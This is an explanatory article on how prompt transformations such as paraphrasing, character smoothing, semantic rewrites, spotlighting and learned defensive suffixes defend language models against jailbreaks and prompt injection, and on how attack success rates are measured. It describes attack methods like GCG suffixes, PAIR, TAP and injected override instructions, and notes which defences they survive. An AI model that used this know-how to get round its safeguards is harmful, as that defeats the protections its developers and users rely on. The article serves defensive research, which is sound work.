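# Transforming prompts before a language model reads them: use in defence, use in attack, and how both are tested

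## Prompt attacks, input transformations and how success is measured

Developers train the large language models they release to refuse some requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud, but users have found many ways around that training. An input transformation is a rule that rewrites a prompt before the model reads it, for example by paraphrasing the text, changing some characters or adding words. Defenders use these rules in the hope that an adversarial prompt depends on its exact wording and stops working once the wording changes. Attackers use them to look for a version of a refused request that the model will answer. Which side gains more is disputed, partly because people disagree about how to count successes. The percentages reported in the literature can therefore look much more settled than they are.

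### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and three standard attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, a third-party attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model processes for an innocent user. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, however, follow the security organisation OWASP in treating jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, though they too separate attacks that the user submits directly from attacks that arrive in outside content. The standard benchmarks test jailbreaks, so most of the numbers are for jailbreaks.

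Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, divide jailbreaks into prompt-level and token-level attacks. A prompt-level attack works through the meaning and framing of readable text, such as role play or an appeal to authority. People can write these by hand, but slowly. A token-level attack uses a computer search to optimise a string of tokens (the word fragments a model takes as input), which is added to the prompt. The string often looks like gibberish.

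*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known token-level attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends an optimised suffix. The search for this suffix uses gradients, which indicate what token changes would make a compliant answer more likely, so the attacker needs the weights of at least one model. The resulting suffix often works on other requests too, and sometimes on closed models that the attacker can only query. The search takes many queries, about 256,000 per request in GCG runs by Chao and colleagues.

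Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) automates prompt-level attacks. One language model writes a candidate prompt, the target model answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacking model revises its prompt based on the result. With a cap of 90 queries per request, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests against Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, using an average of 10 queries per success. GCG succeeded on 56%. Against Llama 2, another open model from that year, PAIR succeeded on only 4% and GCG on 2%.

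*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which extends PAIR. The attacking model writes several variations at each step instead of one (branching), and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target (pruning). Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries each, while the best earlier method succeeded on 60% with 37.7. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested TAP on GPT-4 Turbo with each addition removed in turn. Success fell from 84% to 48% without branching. When they removed pruning instead, success stayed within 12 points of 84%, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries.

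### The defended pipeline

Let x be the prompt, T the transformation, M the target model and J the judge. The defender's system applies T first, so the model receives T(x) and returns the response M(T(x)). The judge, which may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model, returns 1 if the response fulfils the harmful request and 0 if it does not. In an undefended system, T(x) = x.

The judge has to compare the response with q, the harmful request the attacker started from, and not with x, which may hide that request in a story or a block of code. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which surveys 272 studies and reports its own experiments, found that a widely used judge can give different verdicts on an identical response depending on how the request is described to the judge.

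Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the attack itself as a transformation, one that maps the plain request to a new prompt. If A stands for the attacker's rule, then x = A(q), and the whole chain reads:

$$q \;\rightarrow\; A(q) \;\rightarrow\; T(A(q)) \;\rightarrow\; M(T(A(q))) \;\rightarrow\; J$$

A and T are both functions from text to text. The notation doesn't show whether either one is protective, so that has to be measured.

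A training-free transformation follows rules set by its designer, without being fitted to example attacks. A simple case is a standing instruction to paraphrase, which might turn "What time does the library close on Sunday?" into "When does the library shut on Sundays?" Random edits also qualify, such as the character changes made by the defence SmoothLLM.

A pre-trained transformation has settings that are fitted once on sample prompts and then kept fixed. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) uses a search program to evolve a rule for inserting punctuation at certain relative positions in a prompt. The program tries 50 candidate rules at a time on a set of jailbreak prompts, scores the model's responses, recombines the better candidates and repeats this for 105 generations. The winning rule is then applied unchanged to every prompt. Such a rule might turn the library question into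 `What time ;does the library [close" on Sunday?` (an invented example). "Pre-trained" here is unrelated to the pre-training of language models, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

A reader who saw only the altered library question could not tell whether a designer or a search had chosen the positions. But a rule fitted by search reflects any peculiarities of the prompts in its sample.

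### What the attacker knows

Reš and colleagues distinguish attackers by their knowledge of the defence. A defence-unaware attacker prepares prompts against the bare model M, without knowing that a transformation will be applied first. A defence-aware attacker knows that some prompt-level defence is active, but not the rule it uses. A rule-aware attacker knows the transformation T exactly and can search for prompts that succeed after T has altered them. This is the strongest form of what the security literature calls an adaptive attacker.

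Many experiments test only attackers who are unaware of the defence. They take a set of existing attack prompts, put the defence in front of the model and count how many still work, a procedure known as static evaluation. Reš and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments are static. In *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) point out that prompts carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate of attacks on a defence.

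An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their access to the model. Hong and colleagues call access black-box when the attacker sees only outputs, white-box when they have the weights and gradients, and grey-box when they get limited extra signals such as token probabilities. An attacker may have an open model's weights but know nothing about T, or may have read T's source code but only be able to send queries.

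### Two formulas for one name

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the judge counts as fulfilled, at a stated number of attempts. Suppose there are D requests with N attempts at each, and let s(d, n) be 1 if the judge counts attempt n at request d as a success and 0 otherwise. Luo and Han set out the two main versions. The first averages over all attempts:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{D\,N}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s(d,n)$$

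The second counts a request as fulfilled if any of its N attempts succeeded:

$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\max_{n}\, s(d,n)$$

The attempts can use different prompts. Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes on each request and reported the share of requests for which at least one worked. Against Google's PaLM-2, the best single suffix worked on 36.1% of requests, and at least one suffix worked on 66.0%. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request only if all k attempts succeed, which measures how reliable an attack is.

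The table below uses invented data to show the effect of the choice. It covers twenty responses, five to each of four harmful requests. "Off-topic" means a response that neither refuses nor helps, such as a garbled paragraph or a restatement of the question.

| Request | Try 1 | Try 2 | Try 3 | Try 4 | Try 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | refusal | refusal | harmful | off-topic | refusal |
| B | refusal | off-topic | refusal | refusal | off-topic |
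| C | harmful | harmful | refusal | harmful | off-topic |
| D | refusal | refusal | refusal | off-topic | refusal |

A strict judge counts only the harmful responses. A keyword judge counts everything that contains no phrase of refusal.

| Counting rule | Strict judge | Keyword judge |
|---|---|---|
| First try only | 25% | 25% |
| Average over five tries | 20% | 45% |
| Any of five tries | 50% | 100% |
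| All five tries | 0% | 0% |

Somebody could publish any of these numbers as "the attack success rate" without saying anything false.

Real studies show gaps of the same size. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^{N}$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts, which is PAIR's cap, is about 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which a newer method scored 89% and GCG 31% on the same model. The newer method had 392 sampled responses per request in which to find one success, while GCG had only one response. With 392 attempts, a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues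 claim only that the comparison does not show which attack is better.

An attack's success rate therefore means little without the rate for plain, unaltered requests at the same query budget (the number of calls to the target model). Luo and Han report both. Averaged over six models, plain requests succeeded 22.7% of the time with a budget of 5 tries, 30.0% with 15, 34.3% with 36 and 36.8% with 80. On GPT-4o, attacks that assign the model a fixed persona succeeded 0% of the time with 5 tries, compared with 7% for plain requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each plain request from a Llama 2 model at a very high temperature (the setting that controls randomness in the output) and measured a success rate of 83%. In an earlier large comparison, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model, under a different judge.

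The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p is known, but requests differ in difficulty. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the success probability as an unknown to estimate. The spread of success rates across requests matters as much as the average. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average is 20% and so is ASR@10. If every request succeeds one time in five, the average is still 20%, but ASR@10 is 89%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. Over most of the temperature range, raising the temperature left the average success rate for one try near 20% but increased the rate of at least one success in 49 tries, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

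The number of responses each attack is allowed can reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites the request over several rounds with DeepInception, which wraps it in nested fiction. When the rewriting attack had five separate searches and DeepInception had one response, their success rates were 64% and 32%. With at most five responses each, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The equal limit also removed four of the rewriting attack's starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

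### Judges and their errors

Early studies mostly judged success by keywords. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), following Zou and colleagues, counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of strings. Most of the strings are apologies and refusals, but one is just the word "illegal", so a harmful answer containing that word counts as a failed attack. Nonsense counts as a success if it contains none of the strings.

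Nguyen and colleagues found that measured success rates can depend heavily on the judge. They sent a Llama 2 model 50 unaltered harmful requests, 100 times each. At least one response counted as a success for 100% of the requests under a keyword judge, 80% under a fine-tuned classifier, and 50% under a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Attacks that translate the request into languages with little training data had a success rate of 96.0% under the keyword judge and 2.7% under the language model. When the researchers read the final responses from one target model, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

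Better judges exist, but they also err. In the JailbreakBench paper Chao and colleagues compared six against the majority vote of three experts on 300 responses. The keyword judge agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time and wrongly flagged 64.2% of the harmless responses. GPT-4 agreed 90.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 10.0%. Chouldechova and colleagues give the effect on a one-try success rate. If α is the true rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts, then the expected measured rate is

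$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two models have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts successes on one model and undercounts them on the other. Counting a request as fulfilled if any of N attempts succeeds makes false positives more likely. With a false-positive rate of 10% and independent errors, a request that draws ten harmless responses has a 65% chance of being counted as fulfilled.

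### Benchmarks and benign utility

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, contains 500 harmful strings that an attack must make the model output exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. Later researchers noted duplicates among its entries. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with an image, and reserves 410 as a test set on which nobody may tune an attack or a defence. It also fixes the length of the responses to be judged, because the researchers found that changing the length alone could change a keyword-based success rate by up to 30%. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories and stores the attack prompts that people submit. About 45 of its behaviours come from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition, so results on the three sets are not fully independent.

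JailbreakBench also pairs each harmful behaviour with a benign one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for a sham charity's business plan with a question about businesses that misused charitable donations. The benign requests help detect over-refusal, in which a model turns down a legitimate prompt because it resembles a harmful one. XSTest and OR-Bench are larger tests for over-refusal. Benign utility is a broader measure of how well the defended model still answers legitimate prompts of every sort. Luo and Han measure it with AlpacaEval, which uses a judge model to compare the answers with those of a reference model and reports a win rate corrected for length.

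Without such a measure, a transformation that makes prompts unreadable can look like a good defence. Scrambling every prompt into noise would bring the attack success rate close to zero, since an empty or confused answer fulfils no harmful request. A low rate is also ambiguous when evaluating attacks. Hong and colleagues found that the success rate for a heavily disguised request is sometimes low because the model failed to understand the request, rather than because it understood and refused.

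## The case for fixed transformations as a defence

The case for fixed transformations is that adversarial prompts may be more fragile than ordinary ones. An ordinary prompt still works after some rewording or a few typing errors, because the user only needs the model to understand the meaning. An adversarial prompt often comes from a search that stopped at one exact text that got past the model's training, and similar texts may well fail. If so, a defender can slightly change every incoming prompt and break most attacks, while most users still get about the same answer as before.

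Fixed transformations are also practical. They sit in front of the model, so the defender needs neither the weights nor any retraining, and they are not fitted to a sample of known attacks, so they cannot overfit to one. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) sets out four requirements for a defence: it should stop attacks, keep the model useful, add little computation and work with any model. Most fixed transformations meet the last requirement almost by construction, but the other three have to be measured. Nearly all the measurements below come from models released in 2023 or earlier, so they are better evidence of how the defences compare with each other than of how a current model would fare.

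### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

In a simple version of this defence, a second language model rewords the prompt. Jain and colleagues tested this against GCG in their 2023 paper *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They optimised 20-token suffixes on two small open models at once, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, then had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each complete prompt and gave the target model only the paraphrase. They hoped the paraphraser would reword an ordinary request accurately but fail to copy a gibberish suffix.

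| Target model | GCG, no defence | GCG, paraphrased | Plain harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the increase in compliance that the adversarial suffix had caused in Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little for Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without the suffix. Disrupting an attack can only return a model to its usual behaviour, so this defence helps little when the model seldom refuses. Alpaca's compliance rate did fall slightly below its usual level, because GPT-3.5, which wrote the paraphrases, sometimes refused a harmful request instead of paraphrasing it.

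Paraphrasing requires one extra model call per prompt. It also lowered performance on AlpacaEval by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Part of the loss may have occurred because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered a prompt instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues thought paraphrasing was most realistic when combined with a detector. If the detector wrongly flags a harmless prompt, the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal.

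Retokenisation changes how a prompt is split into tokens without changing its text. Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges frequent neighbours into larger tokens. BPE-dropout randomly skips some of these merges, so a model that normally receives "studying" as one token might receive "study" and "ing". A suffix that a search has optimised as a particular sequence of tokens therefore reaches the model as a different sequence. This should matter less for ordinary text, because the training data contain many misspellings and odd splits.

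Retokenisation was a weaker defence than paraphrasing. With 40% of merges dropped, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon-7B. AlpacaEval win rates fell from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco. Retokenisation needs no extra model calls, but it makes the input longer and requires control of the tokeniser, which customers of a closed model usually don't have.

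BPE-dropout also made Vicuna and Guanaco slightly more likely to comply with plain harmful requests. Vicuna's compliance rate rose from 6% under normal tokenisation to 11% under dropout, and Guanaco's rose from 31% to 33%. Jain and colleagues suggest that models learn during training to refuse harmful requests in their usual tokenisation, and that this behaviour generalises poorly when the text is split into different tokens. They speculate that developers could fix this by also applying BPE-dropout during fine-tuning.

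### SmoothLLM and the majority vote

Robey and colleagues tested how fragile GCG suffixes are by randomly changing between 5% and 20% of the characters in each one. Unchanged, the suffixes had success rates of 98% on Vicuna-13B and 51% on Llama 2. At nearly every level of change, the success rate fell by at least half. With 10% of the characters changed, it fell below 1% for some kinds of edit, although the paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about which kinds.

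SmoothLLM turns this observation into a defence with four steps:

1. Make N copies of the incoming prompt.
2. Change q% of the characters in each copy at random. The defender doesn't know where a suffix begins, or whether there is one, so the edits can fall anywhere. They may insert new characters, swap existing ones for random ones, or overwrite one continuous patch.
3. Send every copy to the model, and have a judge classify each response as harmful or safe.
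4. Take a majority vote and return a response from the winning side.

The vote exists because a single altered copy might still work. Let α be the probability that one altered copy of an attack prompt gets a safe response. The edits to each copy are independent, so the chance that exactly t of the N copies are safe follows the binomial distribution, as with t heads in N tosses of a biased coin:

$$b(t)=\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

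SmoothLLM returns a harmful response only if more than half of the copies produced one. The outcome is therefore safe whenever at least half the copies are safe, and adding up those cases gives

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sum_{N/2\,\le\, t\,\le\, N} b(t)$$

With 11 copies, at least 6 must be safe for the majority to be safe. If each copy is safe with probability α = 0.7, the majority is safe about 92% of the time. If α is only 0.4, this falls to about 25%, which is worse than the 40% chance with a single altered copy. As the number of copies N grows, the chance of a safe outcome goes to 1 when α is above one half and to 0 when α is below it.

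With two copies, a tie counts as safe, so the attack has to succeed on both. The probability of stopping it reduces to 1 − (1 − α)², which is 91% for a fragile attack (α = 0.7) and 64% for a sturdy one (α = 0.4). Two copies therefore do almost as well as eleven against the fragile attack and much better against the sturdy one. Robey and colleagues found that using two copies and swapping 10% of characters reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2.

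Everything depends on α, which Robey and colleagues derive from a simplifying assumption. They call a suffix k-unstable if it keeps working while fewer than k of its characters have changed and fails once k or more have. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, the defence swaps M of them, and it draws replacements from an alphabet of v characters. Then

$$\alpha=\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)}\frac{\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}}{\binom{m}{M}}\;\sum_{j=k}^{i}\binom{i}{j}(1-r)^{j}\,r^{\,i-j}$$

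The fraction is the chance that exactly i of the M edits land in the suffix. The inner sum is the chance that at least k of those i edits really change something, since a random replacement has a chance r = 1/v of matching the character already there. (The preprint has M where the first binomial coefficient above has m_S. That looks like a slip, because the resulting probabilities do not generally sum to one.)

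The GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, and the experiments used an alphabet of 100 characters. If k is 5, swapping 5% of the prompt's characters gives α ≈ 0.50, so a majority of an odd number of votes does no better than a single vote, while swapping 10% gives α ≈ 0.99. If k is 8, α is less than 0.01 with 5% swapped and about 0.78 with 10%. The guarantee is very sensitive to k, which a defender can't know for an attack they haven't seen. It also covers only suffixes, and there may be no set number of character changes that would disable a role-play story.

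When the defence used swaps and more than six copies, GCG's measured success rate fell below 1% on both models. However, the paper defines both the defence's vote and the success rate using the same judge, so the measured rate does not count harmful responses that the judge fails to flag.

The defence needs N model calls per prompt instead of one, with N typically up to 20, plus the judging. Robey and colleagues compare this with the roughly 256,000 queries that GCG uses to make one suffix, and conclude that most of the computational burden falls on the attacker. At 20 copies, the ratio is about 13,000 to 1. But the attacker can reuse a suffix, whereas the defender must make the extra calls for every prompt, including the harmless ones.

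Users also get worse answers. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, using 20 copies of each prompt with 5% of characters changed lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Heavier edits generally reduced accuracy further. They can also distort the measured attack success rate, because when many characters were changed, the models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and the keyword judge counted these replies as jailbreaks.

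To recover the lost quality, Robey and colleagues propose a variant that treats a prompt as an attack only if every altered copy produces a harmful response. Otherwise the system returns the model's answer to the original prompt. They report that the variant matched the undefended model on an instruction-following benchmark and was about as robust to GCG and PAIR as the standard version. The description can't be complete, though, because the rule as written would have the system answer the original prompt, which the attacker knows to work, whenever the attack failed on even one copy.

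### Attacks in readable language

GCG is the most favourable test for the fragility argument because its suffixes are exact strings of tokens. PAIR, a prompt-level attack, is a harder test. In the PAIR paper, Chao and colleagues tested prompts from both attacks against SmoothLLM, using ten copies of each prompt with 10% of the characters changed in each copy. For comparison, they tested a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. The evaluation was static, and the GCG prompts used on the two GPT models were transferred from Vicuna.

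| Attack | Defence | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | none | 88% | 4% | 51% | 48% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 39% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| PAIR | perplexity filter | 81% | 3% | 17% | 40% |
| GCG | none | 56% | 2% | 57% | 4% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| GCG | perplexity filter | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

SmoothLLM cut GCG's successes on Vicuna by about nine tenths, but PAIR's by only a little over half. The perplexity filter stopped nearly all the GCG prompts but let most of the PAIR prompts through on Vicuna and GPT-4. We can conclude little from Llama 2, because the attacks rarely worked on it even without a defence.

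The figures for GPT-3.5 are less certain. Chao and colleagues report that SmoothLLM cuts PAIR's success rate from 51% to 10%, a factor of about five, while Robey and colleagues report a factor of 29. The gap is surprising because the two papers share several authors. Both find that SmoothLLM roughly halves PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

With ten copies, SmoothLLM returns a harmful response only if at least six of them produced one, according to the judge inside the defence. The remaining 39% on Vicuna therefore means that for more than a third of the 100 requests, changing one character in ten usually left the attack working. This isn't very surprising, since a person can follow a story with that many typing errors, and so can a capable model. On this evidence, many attacks that depend on meaning are not much more fragile than ordinary text, unlike attacks that depend on exact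 tokens.

Replacing whole words with synonyms does better. Chao and colleagues tested this defence in the JailbreakBench paper, again with prompts made for the undefended model. Across four attacks and four models, the highest success rate was 24%, for PAIR against GPT-4. PAIR had 22% on Vicuna and 21% on GPT-3.5, and GCG had between 11% and 15% on those three models. No attack succeeded against Llama 2. The undefended rates in the table above are for the same 100 requests, but the two papers may have used different prompts and judges, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the drop.

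Chao and colleagues also tried deleting every word that isn't in a dictionary. An attack that combines a written template with a suffix found by random search still succeeded on 91% of requests against Vicuna, compared with 2% under synonym substitution. Presumably the deletions removed the gibberish and left the template intact, whereas the synonyms changed both. A readable attack can evidently depend on its wording even when it still works with typing errors.

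### SemanticSmooth

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) builds a defence on that sensitivity. SemanticSmooth keeps SmoothLLM's copies and majority vote but replaces the character edits with rewrites by a language model. The seven kinds of rewrite are correcting spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing, and reformatting the text with headings and lists. The simplest version applies one kind to all ten copies, which still differ because the model samples a new rewrite each time.

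The rewrites suit different attacks. Spelling correction alters much of a gibberish suffix but changes little of a fluent PAIR prompt. A summary may drop the fictional setting that made a harmful request look acceptable, leaving something closer to the plain request, which the model is more likely to refuse.

Ji and colleagues tested three attacks on 50 AdvBench requests: GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves hand-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. The table shows some of their static results on Vicuna-13B. The last two columns measure benign utility. The first is the share of prompts whose formatting and length instructions the model obeyed, and the second is the AlpacaEval win rate. Lower is better for the attacks and higher is better for utility.

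| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Instructions obeyed | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| One paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 20% | 36% | 50% | 29.8% | 72.2% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Ten spelling corrections | 14% | 52% | 50% | 42.9% | 81.9% |
| Ten synonym rewrites | 10% | 48% | 44% | 37.8% | 74.5% |
| Ten paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% | 76.0% |
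| Ten summaries | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% | 63.1% |

Summarising does better than character swaps in every column except GCG's. With Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it also did better against PAIR and on both utility measures. On GPT-3.5 it lowered PAIR's success rate from 92% to 34% and AutoDAN's from 58% to 0%, while the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 92.7% to 83.4%. This is good evidence that, against readable attacks, changing the wording gives a better trade-off between safety and utility than adding typing errors.

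But the table also shows a trade-off between stopping attacks and keeping the model useful. Spelling correction keeps most of the model's usefulness, but PAIR still succeeds on half the requests. Summarising stops more attacks but lowers the AlpacaEval win rate by nearly 24 points. A fixed rewrite seems to stop readable attacks by discarding content, and it can't distinguish a deceptive frame from something the user needs. For example, if a user asks for a film review entirely in lower case, the summary may mention the film but omit the lower-case instruction.

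Voting over ten copies may help less than one would expect from the extra computation. Ten paraphrases did better than one against GCG but slightly worse against PAIR and AutoDAN. The comparison is confounded because GPT-3.5 wrote the single paraphrase and the target model wrote the ten. Still, the result fits the voting formula if many of the readable prompts still work after most of their paraphrases.

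Ten copies require ten rewrites and ten answers, and a judge then has to classify each answer. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that if a second model does the rewriting or judging, the defender may have to protect that model from attack too. Ji and colleagues avoid this problem for rewriting by using the target model itself, but they use GPT-3.5 as the judge.

With no defence, PAIR succeeded on 86% of requests against Llama 2 in this experiment, compared with 4% in PAIR's own paper and 16% in a separate experiment by Ji and colleagues. The 86% may come from a set of prompts that had mostly worked already. That would be reasonable for comparing defences, but it would make the rates a poor guide to how often PAIR succeeds against Llama 2.

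Ji and colleagues also used the rewrites to study why GCG works. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, 83 of the paraphrases turned the gibberish suffix into a recognisable device, such as an odd output format or a cheerful tone, and the other 17 omitted it. They then showed people one of the model's responses and two paraphrased prompts, and asked which prompt had produced it. The participants were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some suffixes therefore seem to carry a meaning that a paraphrase preserves. But paraphrasing cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 100% to 12%, so the meaning was seldom enough to make the attack work without the exact tokens.

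### Spotlighting against prompt injection

All the defences so far treat the prompt as one piece of text. With prompt injection the defender knows something more, namely which part came from outside. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, use the transformation to mark that part. The model receives a changed version of the outside document, along with a standing instruction that describes the change and forbids it to obey anything written inside. There are three versions:

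- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the document.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that an email might read "The^library^closes^at^six".
- Encoding converts the whole document into a code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it works.

Hines and colleagues wrote 1,000 synthetic documents and had three OpenAI models summarise them and answer questions about them. The standing instruction alone barely protected GPT-3.5, where attacks succeeded 50% to 60% of the time. Delimiting cut the rate by about half. Datamarking lowered it to about 3% for summaries and 8% for questions, and encoding lowered it to 0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions. With datamarking, the rate was 1% for GPT-4 on questions and 0% for the older text-davinci-003 on both tasks.

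Spotlighting also needs no second model or extra calls. Datamarking had no measurable ill effect on GPT-3.5 in four standard language tests. GPT-4 could still do most of its tasks on encoded text, but GPT-3.5 became much worse at them. The 0% for GPT-3.5 may therefore be partly because it could no longer properly read the document, including the hidden instruction. Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest. They advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can imitate them.

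The test was narrow, however. Every hidden instruction was a variation on one demand, to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. An attack counted as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole answer, so a response that summarised the document and also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. Hines and colleagues found the same trends with a looser count. The results are much weaker evidence about instructions that fit naturally into the user's task, such as a request to forward a message.

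It is also unclear why spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues designed it to help the model distinguish the operator's instructions from outside text, but they say they do not clearly understand how it works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker into emails every eight characters. Tests of its components indicated that the marker works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, while mostly preserving the quality of summaries. If that is right, this form of spotlighting is more like retokenisation than its designers intended, and it too relies on the attack being easier to disrupt than the rest of the document.

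Hines and colleagues also tried adding a few example documents to the standing instruction, including one with an injected command and the correct way to handle it. The attack success rate on GPT-3.5 fell below 5%. They still preferred spotlighting, because examples can reflect only known attacks and they found it hard to choose any that did not resemble their own test set.

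## The case for transformations learned in advance

Whoever designs a fixed transformation has to guess which changes will break an attack but leave ordinary prompts usable. SmoothLLM, for example, edits characters at random, so it damages a user's instructions as readily as an attacker's. A defender could instead try many candidate changes on sample prompts, measure how the model responds, and keep the change that works best. The search may take a lot of computation, but the defender runs it only once. Afterwards the chosen transformation adds a few tokens to each prompt, whereas smoothing with ten copies requires the model to generate ten answers per prompt. If the transformation also works on models not used in the search, the defender can protect many models with one search.

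The best-known methods of this kind, from 2024, learn a short text and add it to every prompt. The attack still reaches the model intact, so the added text has to make the model more likely to refuse. AlcaTRAz, from September 2026, instead learns where to insert punctuation in the prompt itself.

### A suffix trained against attacks

*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) adapts GCG's search for defence. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to refuse rather than comply, even after an attacker has rewritten the request.

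Let q be a harmful request, d the defensive suffix, and ⊕ the joining of two texts. The defender has a set 𝒜 of known attacks. In simplified form, RPO finds the attack in that set that works best against the current suffix:

$$A^{*}=\arg\min_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\;-\log P(\text{compliance}\mid A(q)\oplus d)$$

It then improves the suffix against that attack, over all the sample requests:

$$d^{*}=\arg\min_{d}\;\sum_{q}-\log P(\text{refusal}\mid A^{*}(q)\oplus d)$$

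Minimizing the negative logarithm of a probability maximizes the probability, so the attacker's step makes compliance as likely as possible, and the defender's step makes refusal as likely as possible despite the attack. Adversarial training of image classifiers has the same structure, but there the defender adjusts the model's weights, while RPO changes only 20 tokens of text.

Zhou and colleagues trained their suffix on Llama-2-7B with 25 AdvBench requests and three attacks: GCG, PAIR and a popular hand-written role-play template. At each of 500 steps, the program uses gradients to find 256 promising replacements for each token, tries a random batch of 64 candidates, and keeps the best one. Every 50 steps, it generates new GCG and PAIR prompts against the current suffix and again picks the most effective attack for each request. This is meant to keep the suffix from overfitting to one attack.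 The search took a few hours on a single GPU, and they estimate that it takes about an eighth as much computation as finding a GCG suffix. They suggest that the defender has the easier job because models already tend to refuse harmful requests.

On JailbreakBench, the suffix reduced GCG's success rate to 0% on all six models tested, including closed models that the search had not used. It also defended against PAIR better than SmoothLLM, paraphrasing or a perplexity filter did. But Zhou and colleagues also tested PAIR on HarmBench, where the suffix helped much less. The table shows PAIR's success rate on both benchmarks.

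| Model | JailbreakBench, no defence | JailbreakBench, RPO | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82% | 16% | 50.3% | 32.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 0% | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 6% | 36.3% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 6% | 33.8% | 31.2% |

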